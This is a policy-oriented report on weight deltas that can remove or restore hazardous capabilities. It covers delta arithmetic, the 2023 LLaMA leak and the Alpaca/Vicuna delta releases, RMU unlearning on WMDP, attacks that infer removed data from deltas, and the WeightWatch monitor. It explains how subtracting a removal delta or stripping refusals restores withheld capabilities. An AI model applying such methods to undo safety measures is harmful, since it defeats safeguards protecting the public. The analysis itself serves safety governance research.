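# Governing weight deltas that can remove or restore hazardous capabilities

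## What a weight delta is and why it can work in both directions

A weight delta is the difference between the weights of two versions of the same AI model. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training, and the model's output for any given input depends on them. Developers usually take a trained model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller body of data chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions or answering medical questions. This further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the weights. Subtracting each old value from the corresponding new one gives the delta, which people can save as a file and share separately from either model.

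Some deltas change what a model can do in dangerous fields. For example, a developer may use a procedure called unlearning to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The difference between the model's weights before and after unlearning can be saved as a file. Adding this delta to the original model removes the hazardous capability, and subtracting it from the unlearned model restores the capability. This makes the file awkward to govern, because its effect depends on which version of the model its holder has.

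### Adding and subtracting

A weight delta is ΔW = W_new − W_base, where W stands for the weights. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this definition and finds that the main directions of change in a delta correspond to the behaviours that fine-tuning altered, including topics that a model had supposedly unlearned.

Four weights are enough for a worked example. A layer of a network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights taken from one row of a table. Suppose that the second output drives the model's answers on a hazardous subject, and that unlearning changes the weights like this:

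```
   base         removal delta      modified
  2    1           0    0           2    1
  1    3     +    -1   -2     =     0    1
```

For inputs of 1 and 2, the base layer gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 for the first output and 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 for the second, hazardous output. The modified layer still gives 4 for the first but only 2 for the second. Subtracting the delta from the modified weights returns the bottom row to 1 and 3, and the hazardous output to 7. This requires no training and no data about the hazardous subject.

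Subtracting the same delta from the base instead changes the bottom row to 2 and 5 and raises the hazardous output to 12, above its original value. Real networks stack many layers with non-linear steps between them, so overshooting may simply produce a worse model. Undoing a known edit predictably restores the original weights, but the effect of going past them has to be tested.

Any two of the three pieces (base, delta and modified model) therefore give the third. Engineers use this relation to save disk space. *ZipNN* (2024), a paper on compressing models, describes storing one base model in full and only the differences for related models. It considers the need for both the base and the delta to recover a model a major drawback. The same need helps keep a capability out of circulation, though how much it helps depends on which pieces are already public.

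| Public | Secret | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base and modified model | Delta | Compute the delta by subtraction |
| Base and delta | Modified model | Build the modified model by addition |
| Modified model and delta | Base | Recover the base by subtraction, along with anything the delta removed |
| Base only | Delta and modified model | Use the base as it is, or train a new delta |
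| Modified model only | Base and delta | Use the modified model, or try to retrain the missing capability |
| Delta only | Base and modified model | Run nothing, unless the delta also fits a related model |

If a laboratory publishes an unlearned model alongside the original, as some researchers have done, keeping the delta secret protects nothing, because anyone can compute it from the two models. If a developer releases only the unlearned model, anyone who obtains either the delta or the original can use the public model to derive the other. The developer therefore has reason to guard the small delta file as carefully as the complete original.

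### Adapters and the size of a delta

A full delta has as many numbers as the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to avoid a delta that large for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the base weights and writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Training adjusts only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the delta does too. The file that holds the finished A and B is called an adapter. The removal delta in the example above already has this form, since it is the column (0, 1) multiplied by the row (−1, −2).

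A weight matrix of a realistic size, 4096 × 4096, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096, so together they hold 131,072 values, or 1/128 as many. Multiplying B by A gives a full-size delta, but it can change the layer in at most 16 independent directions. With rank 4, and with adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also planned for reversal, so that an operator can switch a running model to another task by subtracting BA, which recovers the base, and then adding the product of a different pair.

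The low-rank restriction often does little to reduce performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each attempt, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. For a model with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million values.

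In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers, just 13 (26 bytes in total), and used a fixed recipe to spread them across a model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The size of that gain depends on which starting score is used, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model from another group's evaluation. The average over six maths benchmarks is more reliable evidence, and there, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked answers, did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers.

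A likely reason is that the reinforcement learning drew out an ability the base model already largely had. Teaching a body of new facts requires a larger delta. If unlearning leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in place, a delta that restores the capability could be very small, and a rule that sorted files by size would miss it.

### Task arithmetic

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) turned these sums into a general way of editing models. They fine-tune a model on one task, subtract the original weights, and call the resulting delta a task vector, τ. They then apply it as θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ is a set of weights and λ is a scaling factor chosen by testing on held-out data. Setting λ to 1 turns the original model into the fine-tuned one, a fraction applies only part of the change, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction.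 Vectors for several tasks can also be added to one model. With two image-recognition tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%.

Their experiment on toxic language used a single delta in both directions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on online comments with high toxicity ratings. The original model produced toxic text 4.8% of the time. Adding the delta raised this to 57%, and subtracting a scaled version lowered it to 0.8%. Subtraction barely reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its perplexity, an error measure on which lower is better, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. A random delta of the same magnitude had no effect. In a similar test on an image model, subtraction cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on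 a general control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

This use of subtraction is less certain to work than undoing an edit, because GPT-2 had learned its toxicity during its original training, along with everything else, and no separate delta for it existed. The researchers made a delta that increased toxicity, then subtracted it, hoping to reduce toxicity. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this result, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns of side effects on abilities the model was meant to keep.

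Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, traced some of the damage to individual weights. They trained a copy of the original model on nothing but the material to be forgotten, and subtracted that delta from the full model:

θ_final = θ_full − (θ_forget − θ_original)

Of the 30 weights that the subtraction would raise most, the majority moved in a direction that also erased knowledge the model should have kept. Shrinking the whole delta by one factor has limited benefit because weights differ in what else they do. Cai and colleagues instead scale each weight's change by how much that weight matters for forgetting compared with retaining, which consistently improved the results. The outcome also depends heavily on the training settings used to produce the delta, so *NegMerge* computes many deltas under different settings and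 keeps only the entries whose signs agree.

The result also depends on which version of the model the delta is computed from. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) computes it on a copy of the model saved before training reached the unwanted documents, then subtracts it from the final model. This worked better than using a delta computed on the final model, probably because the final model has already absorbed the documents and the signal is mixed with other knowledge. The aim, though, was a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular documents. Removing a hazardous subject altogether is a broader task, so this success is only modest evidence that the method would work for it.

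### When reversal is exact

Subtracting a delta restores the earlier model exactly if the person has the version the delta belongs to and there is no rounding error. Rounding is an obstacle because computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. For example, if a weight goes from 10 to 0.11, a format with two significant digits stores the change of −9.89 as −9.9. Adding that stored change to 10 gives 0.10 instead of 0.11.

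*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for sending weight updates between data centres, avoids ordinary subtraction for this reason. It sends most updates as an XOR mask, which marks the stored bits that differ between the two versions. Applying the mask flips those bits and applying it again flips them back, so the delta has no sign and the same operation removes or restores a change. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes the same technique for rebuilding fine-tuned models from their bases without loss.

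Jiang and colleagues need every bit to be right because each of their updates builds on the last, so an error would persist. Someone who only wants to restore a capability can probably tolerate a few weights that are wrong in the last digit.

An ordinary additive delta often works on a close relative of the base model it was made for, whereas an XOR mask works only on the exact version. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports adding the delta that had turned Meta's Llama 3.0 into an instruction-following model to the newer Llama 3.1 base, both in the 8-billion-weight size. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. The transfer was weaker on competition mathematics, where the score rose from 19.3% to 29.9%, compared with 50.3%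 for Meta's version.

Distance between the models explains much of the variation. Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise with five saved stages from the training of one model, OLMo 2. A delta from the neighbouring stage raised the last stage's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the last stage directly, while a delta from the earliest stage lowered the score to 19.6%.

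Directly transferring a delta between models with separate origins may fail. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports a large remaining gap between a transported delta and real fine-tuning, and narrows it by keeping only the entries that agree with the target model's training signal, estimated from a few examples. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) converts deltas between models whose layers differ in width, and reports steady gains over the unmodified target. These results make it plausible that a delta restoring a hazardous capability in one model would partly work in its siblings, but they do not show it, because the tests used ordinary skills such as mathematics and classification.

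### What it costs to make one

The usual estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in which it reads text. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies the same formula for standard dense large language models.

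Take a fine-tune of a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The European Commission's worked examples give an H100, a widely used AI processor, a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assume that training achieves half of that. At that rate the job takes about two hours and twenty minutes of processor time, though a model this large has to be spread over several processors. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA would cut the figure by nearly a third because it skips calculating corrections for the frozen weights. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.5 million times as many. Legal compute thresholds are set for runs of roughly that scale.

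Applying a finished delta takes even less compute than the small fine-tune. It requires one addition or subtraction per weight, or 70 billion operations in this case, which is 60 million times fewer. But a small company or a determined individual could already afford the compute for the fine-tune, so this saving hardly matters. The file mainly saves its user from having to find the right data and know how to train on it. The formula doesn't show whether 10 million tokens would be enough to restore any particular capability.

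### Four kinds of delta

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that people who modify someone else's model can raise its risks either by improving its capabilities or by compromising its safety features. Weight deltas can be divided further into four kinds. Some add a capability that the base model never had, for example through training on specialised biological data. A removal delta lowers a hazardous capability, and a restoration delta brings back one that a developer has removed or withheld. A fourth kind strips refusals by undoing the training that made the model decline dangerous requests, while leaving its knowledge intact.

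A removal delta becomes a restoration delta when someone reverses its sign, so the label describes how the file is used more than the file itself. Restoring knowledge can also be hard to distinguish from stripping refusals. Zhong and Raghunathan steered models with directions taken from the delta and recovered part of what some of them had supposedly unlearned, so at least some unlearning hides knowledge that is still there. The distinction still matters for policy because a delta that strips refusals can release only what the base model already contains, while one that adds a capability may carry knowledge that its user could not easily get elsewhere.

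A government or laboratory worried about any of these could control the base model, the modified model, the data, the delta, or the conduct of whoever combines the pieces. Given the arithmetic, controlling the delta is probably seldom the right choice if the hazardous base is already public or an outsider could train an equivalent delta in an afternoon. The case for controlling it is stronger when the original model is secret, a cleaned version is public, and the data or skill needed to make the delta is hard to get.

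## The LLaMA weight differences of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several groups of researchers published weight deltas for LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, because Meta's licence kept them from publishing whole models. The deltas enabled LLaMA to follow instructions and had nothing to do with hazardous knowledge, but their release tested in practice the idea that people can safely publish a delta as long as its base stays restricted.

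In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta offered the models only for non-commercial research, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It approved applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let approved people reproduce and distribute the software and make derivative works from it, but only for their own non-commercial research. The permission was personal and revocable, and they could not sublicense it. A university group could therefore fine-tune LLaMA but could not give the public Meta's permission to use the result.

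### The leak

Meta controlled access to LLaMA for about a week. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent (a file-sharing download) of the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described what happened next in an interview with The Verge. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces he already had. One contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He told his followers, and Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes putting a full copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data. He assumed that thousands of people got the model that way. He also thought that Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link against its records,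 although doing so would not have recovered the copies.

Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

### Why Stanford and LMSYS published deltas

Ten days after the torrent appeared, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes using an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 examples of instructions with responses for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written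 which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This small test was run by the people who had built the model, but it suggested that a very cheap delta had made LLaMA much more usable.

The group released its data and training recipe immediately but held back the weights, having asked Meta for guidance. The researchers wrote in the project's README (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software) that they would release the weights if LLaMA's creators gave permission. They instead put online the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, dates the file to 13 April. It came under a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use.

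LMSYS, a group with members from several universities, made Vicuna in a similar way, by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of 30 March, put the training cost at about $300. In an evaluation that LMSYS itself called non-scientific, OpenAI's GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's.

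In an early README for *FastChat*, the software that accompanied Vicuna, LMSYS wrote that it planned to release delta weights and was "still figuring out a proper way to do so". It later explained in the FastChat documentation that it had released deltas "to comply with the LLaMA model license". CarperAI used the same format in April for its model StableVicuna, which the European Open Source AI Index lists.

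Stanford and LMSYS could publish their deltas because access to the base model was restricted. Since a delta cannot run without its base, the files were meant to be useful only to people Meta had approved. Users would get the base from Meta, on Meta's terms, so neither Stanford nor LMSYS had to grant a permission it had no right to give.

This legal argument was reasonable, and publishing a delta probably lowered the legal risk without removing it. Both groups calculated their deltas from LLaMA's weights, so a court might have treated the deltas as derivative works too, and Meta's licence allowed those only for the holder's own research.

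### Rebuilding the model

A user who wanted Alpaca had to download the original LLaMA and the difference file. The user first converted Meta's files into the format of Hugging Face, a company whose site and software many developers use to share models. The user then ran *weight_diff.py* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a short program that added the differences to the original weights to produce Alpaca.

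The program has one function for the subtraction, which the Stanford group used to make the difference file, and another for the addition. Alpaca's vocabulary included a padding token, a filler that makes texts equal in length, and LLaMA's did not. Both functions therefore first add the token to LLaMA and enlarge the tables that depend on the vocabulary. Otherwise the two sets of tables would differ in size and the addition would fail.

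To check the result, the program adds up all of the rebuilt model's roughly 7 billion weights. If the total is not within 0.01 of 50637.1836, the program stops and warns that some files may be corrupt. A damaged download or the wrong version of LLaMA would normally change the total, but errors that cancel out would not, such as one weight being 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low. The researchers noted in the code that the check was not rigorous. Finally, the program prompts the rebuilt model to list three technologies that make life easier, so that the user can see whether it produces sensible text.

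To build Vicuna, the user ran one command that gave the locations of the base, the delta and the finished model. The addition needed about 30 gigabytes of memory for the 7-billion-weight version and 60 for the larger one, though an option that split the files and used the disk kept the peak below 16. The FastChat documentation suggests a different check, which is to confirm that the finished folder contains a small settings file matching a copy that LMSYS had posted. This could reveal a problem with how the model handled special markers in text, but not whether the weights were correct.

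Users also had to match the Vicuna delta to their version of FastChat. The first delta worked only with early releases, and the second, from 12 April, only with later ones, partly because LMSYS had changed the marker between conversation turns.

All these checks tested the quality of the rebuilt model. Neither procedure required proof that Meta had approved the user, and a leaked copy of LLaMA worked as well as a licensed one.

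### What the arrangement protected after the leak

The leaked LLaMA weights had been circulating for 27 days when LMSYS announced Vicuna, and for 41 days when the Alpaca difference file appeared. Releasing only weight differences therefore came too late to be a barrier to access. It could still hold back people unwilling to use a leaked model, and perhaps some who found the conversion too difficult.

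Other people soon removed the difficulty as well. A Hugging Face user posted a ready-made model, myaniu's *Vicuna-7B*, whose page describes it as the LLaMA weights plus the Vicuna weights, so visitors could download it without doing the addition themselves. The terms of use could also become unclear once the weights were merged. Another merged copy carried a version of the Vicuna team's *Vicuna Model Card* that gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, on the official page for the delta, gives a non-commercial licence and warns that the file cannot be used directly.

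Keeping the deltas secret would not have achieved much more. The Stanford group had already published its data and recipe, so anyone with LLaMA could train a similar model for about $100. Taori and colleagues argued that, with such a simple recipe public, releasing the weights would add "minimal further risk". Training the base model was far more expensive. LMSYS's cost comparison lists 82,000 hours of processor time for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. Presser mentioned a price of about $2 an hour for renting an A100, a common AI processor at the time. At that rate, the training would cost about $164,000, before counting the data, the staff and any failed attempts.

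A delta limits access to a hazardous capability only to the extent that its base model is hard to obtain. Nobody designed the Alpaca delta to be dangerous, but if it had carried a hazardous capability, needing LLaMA would have stopped very few of the people who wanted to use it.

The arrangement was more useful for licensing. Stanford and LMSYS could publish improvements to LLaMA without distributing Meta's model, and anyone who combined a delta with a leaked copy was responsible for doing so. Companies had reason not to use the results even if the files were easy to get. They would have needed Meta's permission to use the base model. Alpaca had also been trained on output from an OpenAI model, and the Stanford group pointed out that OpenAI's terms prohibited using such output to develop competing models.

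Passing responsibility to users did not give anyone a way to supervise them. The Stanford group had not trained Alpaca to be safe. For its public demonstration, it had added a filter for harmful content and a statistical watermark that helped others recognise the model's output. Neither was part of the weights, and the group acknowledged that people could bypass both once the weights were released. It later closed the demonstration, citing hosting costs and its inadequate filters, but the difference file stayed online.

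### Takedown requests, the senators' letter and Llama 2

Meta tried to restrict access to LLaMA again through copyright law. Within about a week of the leak, Vice reported that the company had asked for a user's copy to be removed, and that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, was warning people not to upload the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent a notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about llama-dl, Presser's repository for downloading the model. The contractor alleged that most of other users' copies of the repository infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in llama-dl's network.

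According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user contested the removal in a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further. That left open whether copyright protects model weights, on which the arrangement partly depended. People who got LLaMA from the torrent had never agreed to Meta's licence, so copyright was probably the company's main claim against them. If copyright does not protect weights, a licence can bind the people who accept it but do little about anyone else.

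On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, also wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. In the letter (US Senate, 2023), they raised the possibility of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. The press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), describes Meta's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal.

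These questions were rightly about the decision to release the base model, since by June no rule about deltas could have limited who had LLaMA. But VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported experts' concern that the letter threatened open-source AI while Congress was considering regulation. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

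Six weeks after the letter, Meta stopped trying to limit access to its models. On 18 July it let anyone who accepted its terms download Llama 2. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allowed users to copy, modify and distribute the model and derivative works, so developers no longer needed to separate their changes from Meta's weights. On 1 August LMSYS released a new version of Vicuna built on Llama 2. Its model card, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, places it under Meta's new licence.

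LMSYS stopped publishing Vicuna as weight differences before Llama 2 was released. On 22 June 2023 it published Vicuna version 1.3 as complete, merged weights, although that version was still based on the original LLaMA. The FastChat release notes mention the change but not the reason for it.

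## An unlearned model published beside its original

The LLaMA deltas added ordinary skills to a model that Meta had tried to restrict. In March 2024 a consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released a model from which it had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Anyone could already download the original, so the release did not keep the knowledge from anyone. The case is still useful because the same method produces a delta that would matter a great deal if a developer kept the original secret.

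### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions (Center for AI Safety, *The WMDP Benchmark*), and the 2024 conference version of the paper has 3,668.

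A public test made of weapons instructions would itself be dangerous, so the question writers chose knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or is part of the hazardous knowledge. They expected that a model without this knowledge would mostly lack the hazardous knowledge too. They removed 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

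A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help much. That is reasonable for a model that never learned the material. After unlearning, though, a low score could also mean that the knowledge is still in the weights but the model can no longer express it, and multiple-choice questions can't distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge.

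### How RMU works

The removal method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which replaced an earlier version called CUT. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, its activations. RMU disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces at one chosen layer, while trying to leave the activations for other text alone. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

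L_forget = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here M_updated(t) is the activations in the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is those in an untouched copy. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far along u the activations on hazardous text should go, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text.

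Suppose each token has only two activations and c·u is (3, 4). A hazardous token with activations of (1, 0) contributes (1 − 3)² + (0 − 4)² = 20 to the forget loss, and training pushes its activations towards (3, 4), where the loss is zero. If an ordinary token's activations have drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), the retain loss is 0.25, and training pulls them back. The later layers then receive normal activations for ordinary text, but they have trouble processing the large, meaningless activations they receive for hazardous text.

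Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub passages on cyberattacks as the hazardous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They left chemistry out because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

They also found that they needed to change the weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so the removal delta is zero in every other layer. A file holding just the changed layers would be much smaller than the model, even without the low-rank factorization that adapters use.

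The table gives the percentage scores before and after RMU for the three models Li and colleagues treated. MMLU is an exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

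RMU removed about 84% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy in biology and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Of three older methods, SCRUB reduced biology accuracy the most, to 43.8%, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 51.2%. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need, and the small change in the MMLU average obscures these losses.

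Li and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether the knowledge was merely hidden. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers off the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on a version treated with CUT. The search used one question from each subject, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

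Neither test involved changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues had mainly closed-weight models in mind, whose developers can apply unlearning just before deployment. They acknowledged that their method did not address people who retrain an open-weight model to restore the knowledge.

### Both versions were public

The Center for AI Safety's model page, *Zephyr RMU*, lists the unlearned model's scores next to those of the original, zephyr-7b-beta, and links to it. A team at Hugging Face released zephyr-7b-beta in 2023. The unlearned model has the permissive MIT licence, so the Center for AI Safety did not need the kind of arrangement that Stanford and LMSYS had used with LLaMA. The Center's file list, *Zephyr_RMU*, shows the complete weights, split into three large files.

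Anyone could therefore compute the removal delta or, more easily, download the original, so a rule against possessing or sharing the delta would have achieved nothing. Taking down the unlearned model would also have achieved nothing, and removing the original would not have affected the copies people already had.

Publishing both versions made sense as research because Zephyr was a small model with limited hazardous knowledge, and other groups could test whether the removal held. Researchers still release unlearned models whose originals can be downloaded. For example, the Hugging Face page *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-uranium*, by the user shirasko, lists a collection of 67 unlearned versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, made with RMU and three other methods.

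### When only the unlearned model is public

Li and colleagues suggested a different arrangement for more important models. The developer would let ordinary users query the unlearned model and give approved people, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original under strict rules. Both models would stay on the developer's servers. A developer could instead publish the unlearned model's weights and keep the original for approved users.

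The delta would then be the sensitive file, since applying it to the public model would restore the original. With RMU, it would cover only three layers, so it would be easy to copy and send. The developer might create it to save bandwidth, since an approved laboratory could download the public model and receive only the delta through a secure channel.

If the delta leaked, anyone with a copy of the unlearned model could combine the two to rebuild the original. The developer could not limit the damage by recalling the unlearned model, because the public would already have copies.

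How much it helps to keep the delta secret also depends on whether the delta reveals anything about the removed material to someone who never runs the restored model, and on whether an outsider can restore the knowledge without the delta.

### What a delta reveals about the removed material

If ten employees earn £400,000 in total, and the remaining nine earn £355,000 after one leaves, the person who left earned £45,000. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, apply this reasoning, familiar from attacks on databases, to machine unlearning. The original model contains information about the removed examples and the unlearned model is supposed not to, so the difference between them should reflect those examples.

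Training leaves this trace because it adjusts the weights using a gradient computed from each example. The gradient gives the direction in which each weight should move, and training takes a small step in that direction. In a simple layer, each weight's step is proportional to the input it received. Suppose a hazardous text produces the inputs 1 and 2, and unlearning lowers the resulting output. The two weights then change by −1 and −2, times the step size. Someone who sees only these changes can tell that the second input was twice as large as the first.

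Hu and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks trained on standard benchmark datasets. With access to both sets of weights, they could recover the content of a removed example, such as an image. With only the outputs of the two models, they could infer which category the removed data belonged to. The attacks worked on approximate unlearning and on exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch without the data. Hu and colleagues also tried three defences, but all of them made the model unacceptably worse at its normal task. *WARP* (2025) proposes a newer defence against this kind of leakage.

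These results transfer only partly to a case like WMDP. Hu and colleagues reconstructed individual examples, whereas unlearning a subject draws on a large collection of documents, whose traces overlap in the delta. RMU also pushes activations in a random direction, so its delta depends partly on that direction as well as on the documents' content. Anyone is unlikely to recover a laboratory protocol from such a delta, but finding out which topics the developer removed is more realistic. That reveals little if the developer has announced that it removed virology, but it could matter if the developer removed something whose importance was not public, such as a newly discovered class of software flaw.

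In large language models, a delta does point to the erased topics. Zhong and Raghunathan used it to recover some of the erased knowledge, and they also use it to monitor queries. Their tool, WeightWatch, takes the 20 main directions of change in each relevant weight matrix and runs the model on ordinary conversations to record how closely its activations normally align with each direction. It flags any query that falls outside the normal range, and it needs no examples of the removed topic.

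They tested it on three unlearned models. It flagged 95.42% of responses on erased topics from a model trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal representation of harmful content. It flagged 91% from a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 36.21% from the unlearned Zephyr. The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was at most 1.79% for all three.

Zephyr's detection rate of about 36% is too low for dependable monitoring. The false-alarm rate was 0.74%, so if one query in a thousand concerned an erased topic, a million queries would produce about 362 correct flags and 7,400 false ones, though the false-alarm rate falls as the tool processes more ordinary text. The result is stronger as evidence of what the delta contains, because 36% is far above the false-alarm rate and the tool achieved it using the weights, without any hazardous examples.

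Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis is less reliable without access to the original model. When they applied it to a modified model's weights alone, the results ranged from perfect detection to near chance, depending on the model. An outside auditor monitoring a public unlearned model would therefore do much better with the delta. But the auditor could also use the delta to restore the original, so a developer that shared it would need to trust the auditor's security as much as its own.

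### Recovery without the delta

Keeping the delta secret is of limited use if ordinary training brings the knowledge back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that this can happen even when the training data contains none of the forgotten material. They chose image classifiers because it is clear there what a model should forget. For biology knowledge, it is hard to tell which training documents contributed to a dangerous ability, or whether a model has recalled a fact or inferred it.

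In the main experiment, the network sorted small pictures into ten classes, and the researchers made it forget a group of unusual aeroplane pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, then rose to nearly 100% after further training on only the remaining pictures. A second network, trained from scratch without the unusual aeroplanes, also scored about 50% on them, because it could recognise half of them from what it had learned from other aeroplane pictures. Its accuracy stayed at 50% after the same further training.

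The comparison rules out the possibility that the retained pictures teach a network enough to recognise the unusual ones, so the unlearned weights must have kept some information about the forgotten pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the effect with many unlearning methods, including one designed to resist later tampering. But the effect depended on the choice of pictures. For typical aeroplanes, the unlearned networks behaved much like the one trained from scratch, since any network that can recognise aeroplanes will recognise typical ones.

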